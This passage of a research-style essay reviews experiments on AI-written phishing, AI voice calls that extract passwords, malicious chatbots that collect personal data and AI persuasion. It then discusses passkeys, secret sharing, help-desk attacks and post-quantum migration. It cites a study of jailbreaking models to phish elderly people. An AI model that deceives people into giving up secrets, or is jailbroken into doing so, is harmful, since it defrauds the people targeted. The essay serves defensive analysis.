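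*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) describes an early test on 112 people, in which emails written by the AI model GPT-4 did about half as well as emails that people had written using an expert method. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) then reported, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that AI emails did as well as those from human experts. They recruited 101 people from universities, told them to expect marketing emails and divided them at random into four groups. In the group sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from an AI system and 56% for AI emails that a person had improved.

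AI did less well in the newest large trial. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9%, with little difference between those written by people and those written by AI. Emails personalised by AI got clicks from 10.0%, compared with 24.2% for those personalised by people.

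| Trial | People in the trial | Clicks on emails by people | Clicks on emails by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test | 112 | 74% | 37% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The last two trials probably disagree because the human writers had different tasks. In 2024 the experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25, while the AI searched the web for each person and wrote to them individually. In 2026 the human writers tailored each email too. The AI was also at a disadvantage in 2026 because the researchers ran freely available models on their own computers and gave them only an email address to start from. Neither trial shows that AI writes better phishing emails than a skilled person who puts in the same effort. The 2024 groups were so small that chance alone could have moved the 54% by about 20 points either way.

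AI has a much clearer advantage in cost. Czybik and colleagues estimate that personalising an email costs about three cents, and that writing to all 3,310 people about whom they found public information would cost only $150. At a 10% click rate, that is about 330 clicks. If a human fraudster needed ten minutes for each email, he could write 48 in an eight-hour day and expect about 12 clicks. Writing to all 3,310 people would take him more than 550 hours.

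People with a low to medium amount of public information about them were the most likely to click, so knowing more about someone did not always help. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about personalised emails at work, suggests one possible reason. Details that fitted a person's job made a message more convincing, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The survey measured whether people said they would click, which may differ from what they would do with a real email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on ratings, and its participants found AI-written emails slightly more realistic than phishing emails from an industry collection.

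Two other field trials used real emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested about 9,000 university employees with messages that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written messages worked about as well as the human-written ones. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, up to three each. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked at least once. The paper calls these people "compromised", but the links led only to an explanation of the study. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison.

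### Telephone calls that asked for a password

The experiment closest to the argument about a superhuman persuader tested vishing, which is phishing by voice. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an AI system that could hold a spoken conversation and had it call 240 paid volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an imaginary company and received three calls, and in one of them the system tried to get a secret. The secret was the secretary's username and password, her social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, all fictitious.

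The researchers gave four groups of 60 increasingly strong warnings. The table shows how many people out of 20 revealed each secret.

| Warning | Password | Social security number | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| The same, with examples that included passwords | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| A stronger reminder, and news that callers had tricked the company before | 6 | 8 | 6 |

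Overall, 52% of participants gave the secret away. Warnings reduced the figure from 77% to 33%, but six of the 20 people given the strongest warning still told the AI their password. With so few people, the true rate with that warning could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%.

The success rate would probably be lower outside the experiment. The password opened nothing and the company did not exist, so the volunteers lost nothing by revealing it, and their role encouraged them to be helpful. On the other hand, a newer system might do better. The one tested ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and often interrupted people who were spelling out a password, so they had to start again. No human fraudsters made calls for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than they would have been.

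Of the 116 volunteers who did not reveal the secret, 48 put the caller off without openly refusing, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or suggesting an email to the company. Longer calls were less likely to obtain the secret. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that extra time gives people more chances to notice something wrong, which would count against the idea that a persuader needs only enough time. But reluctant people may have taken longer to get off the phone.

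Newer research on AI voices doesn't settle this. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether people could recognise an artificial voice from the openings of scam calls, but the recordings stopped before the caller asked for anything.

### Chatbots that collected personal details

A chatbot can also collect information while it appears to be helping with something else. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. Three were ordinary, and nine had instructions to ask for personal information. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot.

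More than 90% of the people who talked to the nine malicious chatbots disclosed something personal. When the researchers used a form to ask for personal details before a chat, only 24% of people gave any. The details were mostly harmless, and the most common were age, hobbies and country. People disclosed their health or income less often. The researchers did not try to get passwords.

The researchers also checked whether some of the answers were true, which the chocolate surveys did not do. They compared what people told the chatbots with what they had told the recruitment website, and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the more demanding chatbots, which got the most details but also made people uneasy. Only four had talked to the more sympathetic version, which collected less than the demanding chatbots but more than the ordinary ones. People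 trusted it about as much as an ordinary chatbot.

This makes the gentler chatbot more worrying than you would think from the totals, because a thief needs true information. Researchers also shouldn't count every disclosure as a success, because if people will lie to a chatbot about their age, they may well lie about a password.

### A week of friendly messages

An AI could also earn someone's trust before asking for anything. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested this over seven days with 22 people in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Each participant exchanged messages with two partners and believed both were human, though one was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's.

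This supports the claim that an AI can build trust at least as well as a person. But the 46% who complied with the AI were only about ten of 22 people, compared with about four who complied with the human partner, so a larger study could give quite different figures. The result also concerns a request from a new acquaintance, and more than half of the participants did not comply when the AI made it.

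Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, many of them victims of human trafficking, from organisations that run romance and investment scams, and found that these organisations already used language models widely.

### Donations and changed opinions

Other experiments measured persuasion but did not involve secrets. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the comparison with champion debaters described earlier, also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate to charity. In the experiment, 2,888 people had a short text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

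The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by the fundraisers. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. That figure is more relevant to passwords, because a person either discloses a password or doesn't.

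Even the smaller figure is weak evidence of whether AI could extract guarded secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier charity experiment because people lose almost nothing by giving in, and the same objection applies here. Nobody had warned these participants against donating, whereas banks warn their customers never to reveal a password. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake.

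In their experiments on opinions, 48% of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Even the AI, which did best, failed to persuade about half of the opponents it talked to.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, its effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable. Fading would matter less to a thief, who needs a password only once, than to an AI trying to win someone's loyalty. The experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

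### Guessing the password instead

A language model might obtain a password without talking to anyone, by learning from leaked passwords what people tend to choose and then guessing. Older programs already do this well, so a new model has to beat a high standard.

*Password Guessers Under a Microscope* (2020) compared several password-guessing programs, most of which made 300 million guesses. The simplest just tried every password in a previously leaked list. Using a list from Twitter, it guessed 56.7% of the passwords in RockYou, a 2009 leak. That was only 10.14% lower than the result of the best program, which learned common patterns and used them to make new guesses. Most of the success therefore came from people choosing the same passwords.

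An attacker with a stolen file of fast hashes could make 300 million guesses in three milliseconds, at the rate of 10^11 a second used earlier. With Argon2id, which is deliberately slow, the same number would take one graphics card about two months. A model that guesses in a better order would help most against Argon2id, because each guess takes much longer.

General knowledge of language is not enough to produce that order. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) asked three small language models to guess passwords without training them on any, and they did poorly compared with traditional methods. Models trained on leaked passwords do better. PassGPT (2023) guessed about twice as many previously unseen passwords as earlier neural networks of a different type, though those networks are easier to beat than the best traditional programs. Its successor, *PassGPT+* (2026), starts from GPT-2, an old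 model that had already learned from ordinary text.

Personal details could matter more. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that a model could search social media for facts about someone and then guess the passwords that person would be likely to choose. The paper presents this as likely but gives no success rate. Such a model could use facts like age and hobbies, which people freely told the chatbots.

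This kind of guessing would be most useful at a login page that allows only a few attempts. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022) points out that most research has instead studied attackers who already have a leaked password file. Neither approach would help against a password that a computer picked at random.

### Which claims the experiments support

It is close to proven that existing AI systems could get a password from somebody in a large group, which is the weakest claim about a superhuman persuader. The best evidence is the telephone experiment. Suppose real employees were thirty times harder to fool than the role-players who received the strongest warning, so that only 1% revealed their password. An attacker who called 500 of them would still have about a 99% chance of getting at least one password. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of each successful attack at between $0.50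 and $1.16, which works out to about 40 cents a call, so 500 calls would cost around $200. Whether the password was useful would depend on how the company's login worked.

Obtaining secrets from people doesn't require superhuman persuasion, and humans have done it without AI. For example, Heiding and colleagues cite an attack on the casino company MGM that involved social engineering and cost the company about $100 million. So far, AI adds the ability to try this on many more people for very little money.

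The claim that an AI could get a password from most people has much less support. The telephone system got one from 14 of 20 people, but only when they had received no warning and had nothing to lose. With even a mild warning, the number dropped to eight. The chatbots got personal details from nearly everyone, but these were facts that people often share in casual conversation. None of these experiments gave an AI months to work on someone with a real secret.

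These experiments don't directly support the strongest claim, that an AI could get a password from any person it chose. In every group that received a telephone call asking for a secret, some people refused to reveal it. Their refusals don't disprove the claim either, because each person received only a single call from a 2023 AI model, and a far more capable system might have found another approach.

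Researchers could test this more directly without using anyone's real accounts. They could give each participant a secret phrase, promise them £1,000 for keeping it secret for a month, and warn them that an AI would try to get it. The strongest claim would become much more believable if nearly everyone lost the money. If nearly everyone kept the phrase secret, that would be reassuring about the AI tested, but not about a better one.

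## Whether systems can be built so that deceiving one person is not enough

People can't give away a secret they don't know, and a secret is much less useful to a thief if it works only together with someone else's. These are the main replies to the argument that a superhuman persuader could obtain anyone's password. As before, "breaking encryption" means getting a key, or access to an account, through people rather than mathematics.

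### How a passkey login works

Suppose a bank's customer replaces her password with a passkey on her phone. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the technical standard for passkeys, describes how she would create one:

1. She logs in to the bank's website in the usual way, and the site asks her browser for a new passkey.
2. Her phone asks for her fingerprint or PIN, then generates a private key and a matching public key for this bank alone.
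3. The phone keeps the private key. The bank stores the public key with her account.

Every later login uses that pair of keys:

1. The bank's server sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the phone, together with the address of the site that sent it.
3. She approves the login, and the phone signs the challenge and the address with the private key for that site.
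4. The server checks the signature with her public key and logs her in.

Suppose an AI convinces a bank customer that the bank's website has moved to a new address, and sends her to a perfect copy of it. She would type a password there, but with a passkey she has nothing to type or read out. The browser looks for a key that belongs to the false address and finds none. The false site could forward a real challenge from the bank, but the browser would not use her key for the bank to answer it, because the request came from the wrong address. If she made a new passkey for the false site, the bank would not accept its signatures.

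NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. The six-digit codes that many banks send by text message don't meet this definition, because a fake site can collect the code and enter it on the real site a few seconds later.

Passkeys have a similar problem when someone uses the passkey on her phone to log in on a laptop. The laptop shows a QR code for the phone to scan, and an attacker could send her the code from his own login attempt. NIST therefore also requires a short-range radio link to confirm that the phone and the computer are close together. An attacker in another country can't pass this check by persuading her.

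*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews known attacks on passkeys and adds some new ones. It concludes that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true" and that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources. That is less reassuring against an AI that can easily supply the effort, but the attacker still has to defeat a device or a browser and can't just ask the user for the secret.

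Passkeys would not protect against an AI that could break the cryptography they rely on. Their signatures typically use elliptic curves or RSA, so an AI that could quickly compute private keys from public ones could log in as any user whose public key it had, without speaking to anyone.

### What happened when companies adopted hardware keys

The best field evidence comes from hardware keys, small devices that plug into a computer and sign challenges in the same way. Google began requiring them for all its staff in early 2017. In 2018, when it had more than 85,000 employees, it said it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of their work accounts since the requirement began.

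Cloudflare reported in 2022 that attackers had sent its employees text messages linking to a fake login page, and that three employees had entered their passwords. The attackers tried the passwords but could not log in without the employees' hardware keys. In a similar attack at about the same time, attackers accessed customer data at Twilio, a communications company.

These are the companies' own accounts, and companies that adopt hardware keys probably take other precautions too. But in the Cloudflare case, the attackers deceived three people and still failed, as supporters of hardware keys would predict.

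Passkeys have since brought the same method to ordinary customers. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that promotes them, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one passkey. According to Shamas (2026), the alliance's marketing chief, there were just over 100 certified products and only a few deployments in 2016.

The figures do not show how many accounts a passkey protects when an attacker tries to persuade the owner. Many websites still accept the old password, and an attacker can ask the owner for that instead.

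### Splitting a key between people

Some keys are too important to leave with one person. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir showed how to divide a key into pieces so that any set of a chosen size is enough to recover the key, while any smaller set reveals nothing about it.

The simplest version uses a straight line. Two points are enough to draw a line, but countless lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 6 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 is kept.

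1. Pick a random slope, say 4. The line is y = 6 + 4x, and the secret is its height at x = 0.
2. Give Alice the height at x = 1, which is 10. Give Bob the height at x = 2, which is 14, or 3 modulo 11. Give Carol the height at x = 3, which is 18, or 7.
3. Alice and Bob can recover the secret together. From x = 1 to x = 2 the line goes from 10 to 3, a change of −7, which is the same as 4 modulo 11. One step back from Alice's point gives 10 − 4 = 6.

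An AI that persuaded Alice to reveal her share would know only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the AI has learned nothing about the secret. As with the one-time pad, this is true even if the AI has unlimited computing power. A real system replaces 11 with a prime larger than any possible key, and uses a curve instead of a line if recovering the secret takes three or more people.

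Shamir also explains how to replace the shares without changing the secret. Suppose the new slope is 9, so that Bob's new share is 2. If an AI got Alice's old share in January and Bob's new one in June, it would calculate 7, which is the wrong answer. An AI that needed months to win each person's trust would have to get enough shares from the same set before they were replaced.

He suggested the method for a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a machine signs a cheque after reading any three cards. The machine has to reassemble the whole key briefly, and malicious software could copy it then. Designers can avoid this by giving each executive a separate key and having the bank refuse any cheque with fewer than three valid signatures.

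### Joint approval and enforced delays

Joint approval removes the assumption that persuading one person is enough. How much this helps depends on how persuasive the attacker is. The table assumes that the attacker approaches all three people and that each decides independently:

| Chance that each person gives in | One person can approve | Any two of three must approve | All three must approve |
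|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 73% |

Requiring two approvals out of three is far safer than relying on one person when the attacker is an ordinary fraudster. It is slightly less safe when the attacker persuades people nine times in ten, because the attacker can fail with one approver and still get the other two. Requiring everyone's approval is always safer, but Shamir warns that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group.

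The approvers also may not decide independently. If one forged message from the chief executive convinces all three, three approvals protect little better than one. Multiple approvals work best when the approvers check the request in different ways. For example, one could telephone the chief executive while another examines the contract.

A delay also means that deceiving the victim for a moment is not enough. A bank could hold every large transfer to a new account for a day, notify the customer by several routes and let her cancel it. If there were a 5% chance each hour that somebody noticed the fraud, a one-day delay would stop about 71% of frauds and a three-day delay about 98%.

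A delay gives people time to discover the deception and cancel the action. It doesn't have to last until the persuasion wears off, which took months in the experiments on opinions and donations. Delays don't help once an attacker has copied private information, because nobody can undo the copying.

### Passwords that people cannot describe

In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues tried to create a password that its owner could use but not reveal. They taught it as a skill that people can perform without being able to explain how, like riding a bicycle.

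Participants recruited online played a game in which circles fell down six columns, and they had to press the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. Five-sixths of the circles followed a hidden, repeating sequence of 30 keys, and the rest were random. The sequence contained every ordered pair of different keys exactly once, so that no key or pair stood out. About 248 billion sequences meet this condition, which gives the password about 38 bits of entropy. Training took 30 to 45 minutes.

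To log in, the player spent five or six minutes on a game that mixed her own sequence with two unfamiliar ones. She passed if she did reliably better on her own. Just after training, participants hit 79.2% of the circles in their own sequence and 70.6% in the others. The difference was clear for the group but not for every individual:

| When the test took place | People tested | People who did reliably better on their own sequence |
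|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 35 | 25 (71%) |
| After one week | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| After two weeks, with a test twice as long | 80 | 49 (61%) |

A login system that rejected between three and five of every ten rightful users would be unusable, though longer training might improve it.

The researchers also checked how much participants consciously knew. The first group rated how familiar several sequences looked from 0 to 10, giving their own sequence an average of 6.5 and the unfamiliar ones 5.15. They had some sense of having seen their own sequence, but probably remembered far too little to write down its 30 keys. One participant reported noticing two repeating patterns but was unsure which keys they involved.

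An interrogator might try to extract the sequence by making a captive play short fragments and seeing which ones she played best. The researchers tried this on 34 people with all 150 possible three-key fragments. It failed, since people hit 73.9% of the keys in fragments from their own sequence and 73.2% in the others. However, the 2014 version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* reports that people do show their knowledge on fragments of five to seven keys. There are thousands of these, so testing them all would be slow, but an attacker who found one correct fragment could try to extend it one key at a time.

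Such an attacker might not need force. Michael Kohne, a reader of Schneier on Security's *Implicit Passwords* (2012), commented that it might be easier to trick someone into revealing a secret she doesn't know she has. An AI could offer her a free online game containing the right fragments, and she would have no reason to refuse. The post itself praised the direction of the research but found the system unrealistic because people won't spend that long learning a password and logging in.

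The system has other limits. The server must know the sequence to run the test, so a persuader could approach someone who runs the server. Anyone who records several logins can work out the sequence. The user must also appear in person, because an attacker could otherwise make her log in remotely and then take over the session.

*Chill-Pass* (2016) treats coercion as a separate problem, and suggests that a system would need to detect physical signs of stress in the user. This might catch someone acting under threat, but it would not catch a customer who calmly believes she is helping her bank.

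### When the help desk lets the attacker in

People lose phones and forget passwords, so most organisations have a help desk that can restore access.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, suffered a damaging cyberattack in August 2023. It later sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the suit includes partial transcripts of calls to the help desk. In one, the hacker says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent replies, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

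According to The Record, the suit alleges that the agent reset the employee's passwords for their main login account and the company's private network without verifying the caller's identity. SecurityWeek reports that, over several calls, staff also allegedly helped the attackers reset multi-factor authentication, the extra check meant to stop someone who has only a password. Cognizant denies responsibility and says it reasonably performed the narrow job Clorox hired it to do.

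If the allegations are true, the attacker needed little skill at persuasion. Better procedures would have stopped that caller, but might not stop a more capable one. Clorox's rules required staff to verify callers with an online tool or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. An AI could probably find the username and the manager's name before it called.

The same weakness can defeat the protection a passkey gives. If a website lets anyone logged in with a password create a passkey, a thief with the password can add one on his own phone. Many passkeys also synchronise between a person's devices through an online account, so anyone who can reset access to that account may be able to obtain the passkeys.

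An organisation can close these gaps by requiring an existing passkey before anyone adds another, and by giving each user a spare hardware key to keep in a safe place. It can also require account recovery to take several days and involve two members of staff. Each rule makes things harder for honest people who have lost their phones. The strictest rule is to allow no recovery at all. Nobody can then trick the help desk into restoring access, but a user who loses every key loses the account permanently.

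### What a superhuman attacker could still do

Even if an AI could persuade anyone it contacted to do anything within their power, a fake website would still get nothing useful from a passkey, and one share of a divided key would still reveal nothing about the key. The AI would therefore ask people for something else.

An AI could ask a bank customer to log in to the real website and send the money herself. She would reveal no secret, and every signature would be genuine. Fraudsters already do this by telling people that their savings are in danger and must be moved to a "safe" account. No login method can prevent it, because the bank is dealing with the right person. The bank can only limit what she can do. If it caps transfers at £1,000 a day, she can't send £50,000 today, even if she wants to.

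Malicious software could wait until a user had logged in and then change the details of a payment. This attack depends on skill with software, although persuasion may help to get the program installed. NIST recommends devices that require a deliberate action for each login, such as pressing a button, to make it harder for software to use a key unnoticed. The user can't see what she is approving if the device has only a button, so a safer device would show the amount and recipient on its own screen. An AI that could find flaws in any software might defeat even that device, unless the device was simple enough for engineers to verify.

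Joint approval would still force the AI to reach several people, and an organisation could make this difficult by keeping their names secret and refusing to let outsiders contact them. The AI would also have to stop all of them from raising the alarm. A delay would help only if somebody was likely to notice the fraud in that time. If the AI was so convincing that the chance of discovery fell from 5% an hour to 0.1%, a three-day delay would stop only about 7% of frauds.

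If nobody could resist or report the AI, no number of approvers would be enough, and only rules that the approvers can't waive would hold. But people maintain the software that enforces those rules, and the AI could talk them into weakening it. The designers could prevent this by making the software impossible to change, but then nobody could repair it.

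## Whether broken encryption could be replaced in time

If nobody can alter a device, an attacker can't talk anyone into altering it, but its owner also can't replace its cryptography if that fails. "Breaking encryption" here means a practical attack on the public-key algorithms in everyday use, at their real key sizes. The harm from such an attack would depend on how much traffic eavesdroppers had already recorded and how quickly users could switch to another algorithm.

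### Why a break would expose old messages

An eavesdropper can record a visit to a bank's website today without being able to read it. The recording includes the public values that the browser and server exchanged to agree on a secret. Anyone who later learns to compute the private values from these public ones can work out the AES key and decrypt the whole recording, however strong AES is. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

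The damage would depend on which algorithm failed. TLS 1.3 uses RSA only for signing, so breaking RSA would not let an attacker decrypt recorded TLS 1.3 traffic. An attacker who broke elliptic-curve cryptography could decrypt it, unless the connection had also used post-quantum encryption.

Replacing an algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years, according to AI Frontiers, which cites NIST. The security company QuSecure told MeriTalk that replacement is slow partly because many applications and devices come with their own cryptographic code, so an organisation has to update each one separately.

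An inequality usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when it is too late to start replacing an encryption algorithm. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. If x + y > z, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a law firm's documents must stay secret for 10 years, the firm needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and its current encryption is broken in 12 years. A document sent just before the switch has to stay secret until year 17, but an eavesdropper who recorded it can read it in year 12. Of the documents sent before the switch, only those from the first two years stay secret long enough. To protect everything, the firm would have to finish the switch within two years.

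If AI brought the break forward to year 3, even switching today would be too late for some documents, because anything eavesdroppers had recorded in the past seven years would become readable too soon.

Signatures are different because an attacker can't use a forged signature to log in to a past session. For signatures, x is zero, and finishing the replacement before the break is enough. However, some devices can check signatures only with the algorithm they were built with, so y for those devices is as long as they stay in use.

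AI also makes z harder to estimate. A quantum attack requires building a machine, which gives some warning, though Cloudflare (2026) argues that progress on such machines is disappearing from public view. But an attacker who found a fast method for ordinary computers could use it the same day. z ends when the first attacker has the method, and that attacker may keep it secret.

### How much has already changed

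Governments set their timetables with quantum computers in mind. In its June memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies 120 days to submit a plan and until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible. An executive order the same month also called for a pilot project by the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already set out a three-phase migration in *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*.

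| Deadline | Who | What should be finished |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own systems |
| 2027, previously 2029 | Cloudflare | The switch to post-quantum certificates |
| 2028 | British organisations | A list of what needs upgrading, and a plan |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | Setting up keys, in the most important systems |
| 2031 | British organisations | High-priority upgrades |
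| End of 2031 | US federal agencies | Signatures, in the most important systems |
| 2035 | Both governments | Everything else |

US agencies have to replace key exchange before signatures because encrypted traffic recorded now could be decrypted later. Google and Cloudflare now worry more about signatures. Someone who could forge signatures could log in to other people's systems or send out malicious software as an official update.

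Web browsing has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that it protected more than half of the human traffic reaching the company. The share was over 65% by April 2026 and 73% by December, when Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* appeared. Most people did nothing to switch, because their browsers updated automatically.

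Those figures cover only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, which then relays the request to the website's own server. Only 18% of those servers support post-quantum encryption, so someone who records the traffic between Cloudflare and a website's server may still be able to read it later.

Certificates have hardly begun to switch to post-quantum signatures. These signatures slow down connections because a browser and server must exchange about 15 kilobytes to set one up. Cloudflare plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates, in which one signature covers a large batch of certificates and each site sends only a short proof that its certificate is in the batch.

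Replacing encryption will probably take longest inside large organisations. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, compared the work to fixing the millennium bug and asked people to imagine having to change every piece of software that communicates over the internet (in LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*). Jeffrey Hoffstein, a mathematician at Brown University who helped to invent lattice cryptography, told AFP that banks responded with "a big yawn" when he urged them to switch (reported in The Standard). Gongora, a professor at De Montfort University, found organisations more receptive, but they still asked whether the switch could wait a few years.

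### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave a different warning. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports their joint statement that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not say which cryptography was affected. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly because AI was changing so fast.

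The NSA sounded more worried in its own announcement, calling the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat". Its advice applied to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the steps, which include making an inventory of vulnerable algorithms, buying only equipment that meets the new requirements and replacing hardware that can't be updated.

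Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a statement of support, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). They urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible, but gave no further details of what had been found.

The NCSC responded on 3 December, telling organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to its existing timetable and finish the most urgent work by 1 January 2031. It recommended "a measured approach" for most others. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Whitehouse told reporters that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use, but that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

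OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest account on 5 December. They said that researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that help to secure the internet. The problem lies in the mathematics rather than in any program. The companies said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

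These statements make the earlier rumours about RSA and elliptic curves more credible, because the companies confirm that they found something and that post-quantum algorithms are the remedy. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed on the findings. When asked on X what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that on 3 December Google and Mozilla also announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

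None of this shows that anyone can compute a private key of the size people use. An attack that cut the work from 2^112 steps to 2^95 would be a serious weakness but not an immediate threat. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own deadlines forward by several years, so they evidently think the danger could grow quickly, but outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the attack.

### Hybrids, longer keys and spare algorithms

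The lattice papers gave some people a reason to delay adopting a standard that might soon fail. CIRG advised against waiting, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs. It also recommended several ways to limit the damage if one of the new algorithms fails.

In a hybrid connection, a browser and server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to make their working key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods. If each method had an independent 10% chance of failing while the data still mattered, the chance of both failing would be 1%. Cloudflare has supported hybrid connections since 2022.

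The elliptic curve protects the connection if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw like the one in SIKE. It won't help against a large quantum computer, and it may not help against whatever the AI companies have found. In either case the connection depends on ML-KEM alone. A hybrid of two post-quantum methods, such as ML-KEM and one that uses error-correcting codes, would still have a backup, but can be much more expensive:

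| Method | Data sent to set up a key |
|---|---|
| Elliptic curve | 64 bytes |
| ML-KEM, middle size | 2,272 bytes |
| Elliptic curve and ML-KEM, middle size | 2,336 bytes |
| ML-KEM, largest size | 3,136 bytes |
| Classic McEliece, smallest size | about 261,000 bytes |

**Longer keys.** CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. The NSA already requires the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and AES with 256-bit keys, for national security systems (Stern 2026, slides). The largest ML-KEM sends 38% more data than the middle size, which would make little difference to most websites. Longer keys protect well against attacks that improve gradually, but poorly against an attack that breaks the whole scheme. The strongest version of SIKE took only about 20 hours longer to break than the weakest.

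**Cryptographic agility** is the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system. TLS already has some of it, because the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server chooses one. Agile equipment also needs spare memory and processing power for algorithms that nobody has designed yet, which makes it more expensive. Agility can also weaken security. If a system keeps an old algorithm switched on for customers who still need it, an attacker may be able to trick two modern computers into using it.

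CIRG wants NIST to standardise public-key systems based on different kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient. For signatures, NIST already has a conservative option in SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. The Block reports that Justin Drake, a researcher on the Ethereum cryptocurrency, told other projects to skip lattice signatures and use hashes. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from hash functions, so encryption needs alternatives based on other mathematics. The drawback is that a few hundred specialists would have to study more designs, and both SIKE and HAWK passed several rounds of review before they failed.

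### If all public-key encryption failed

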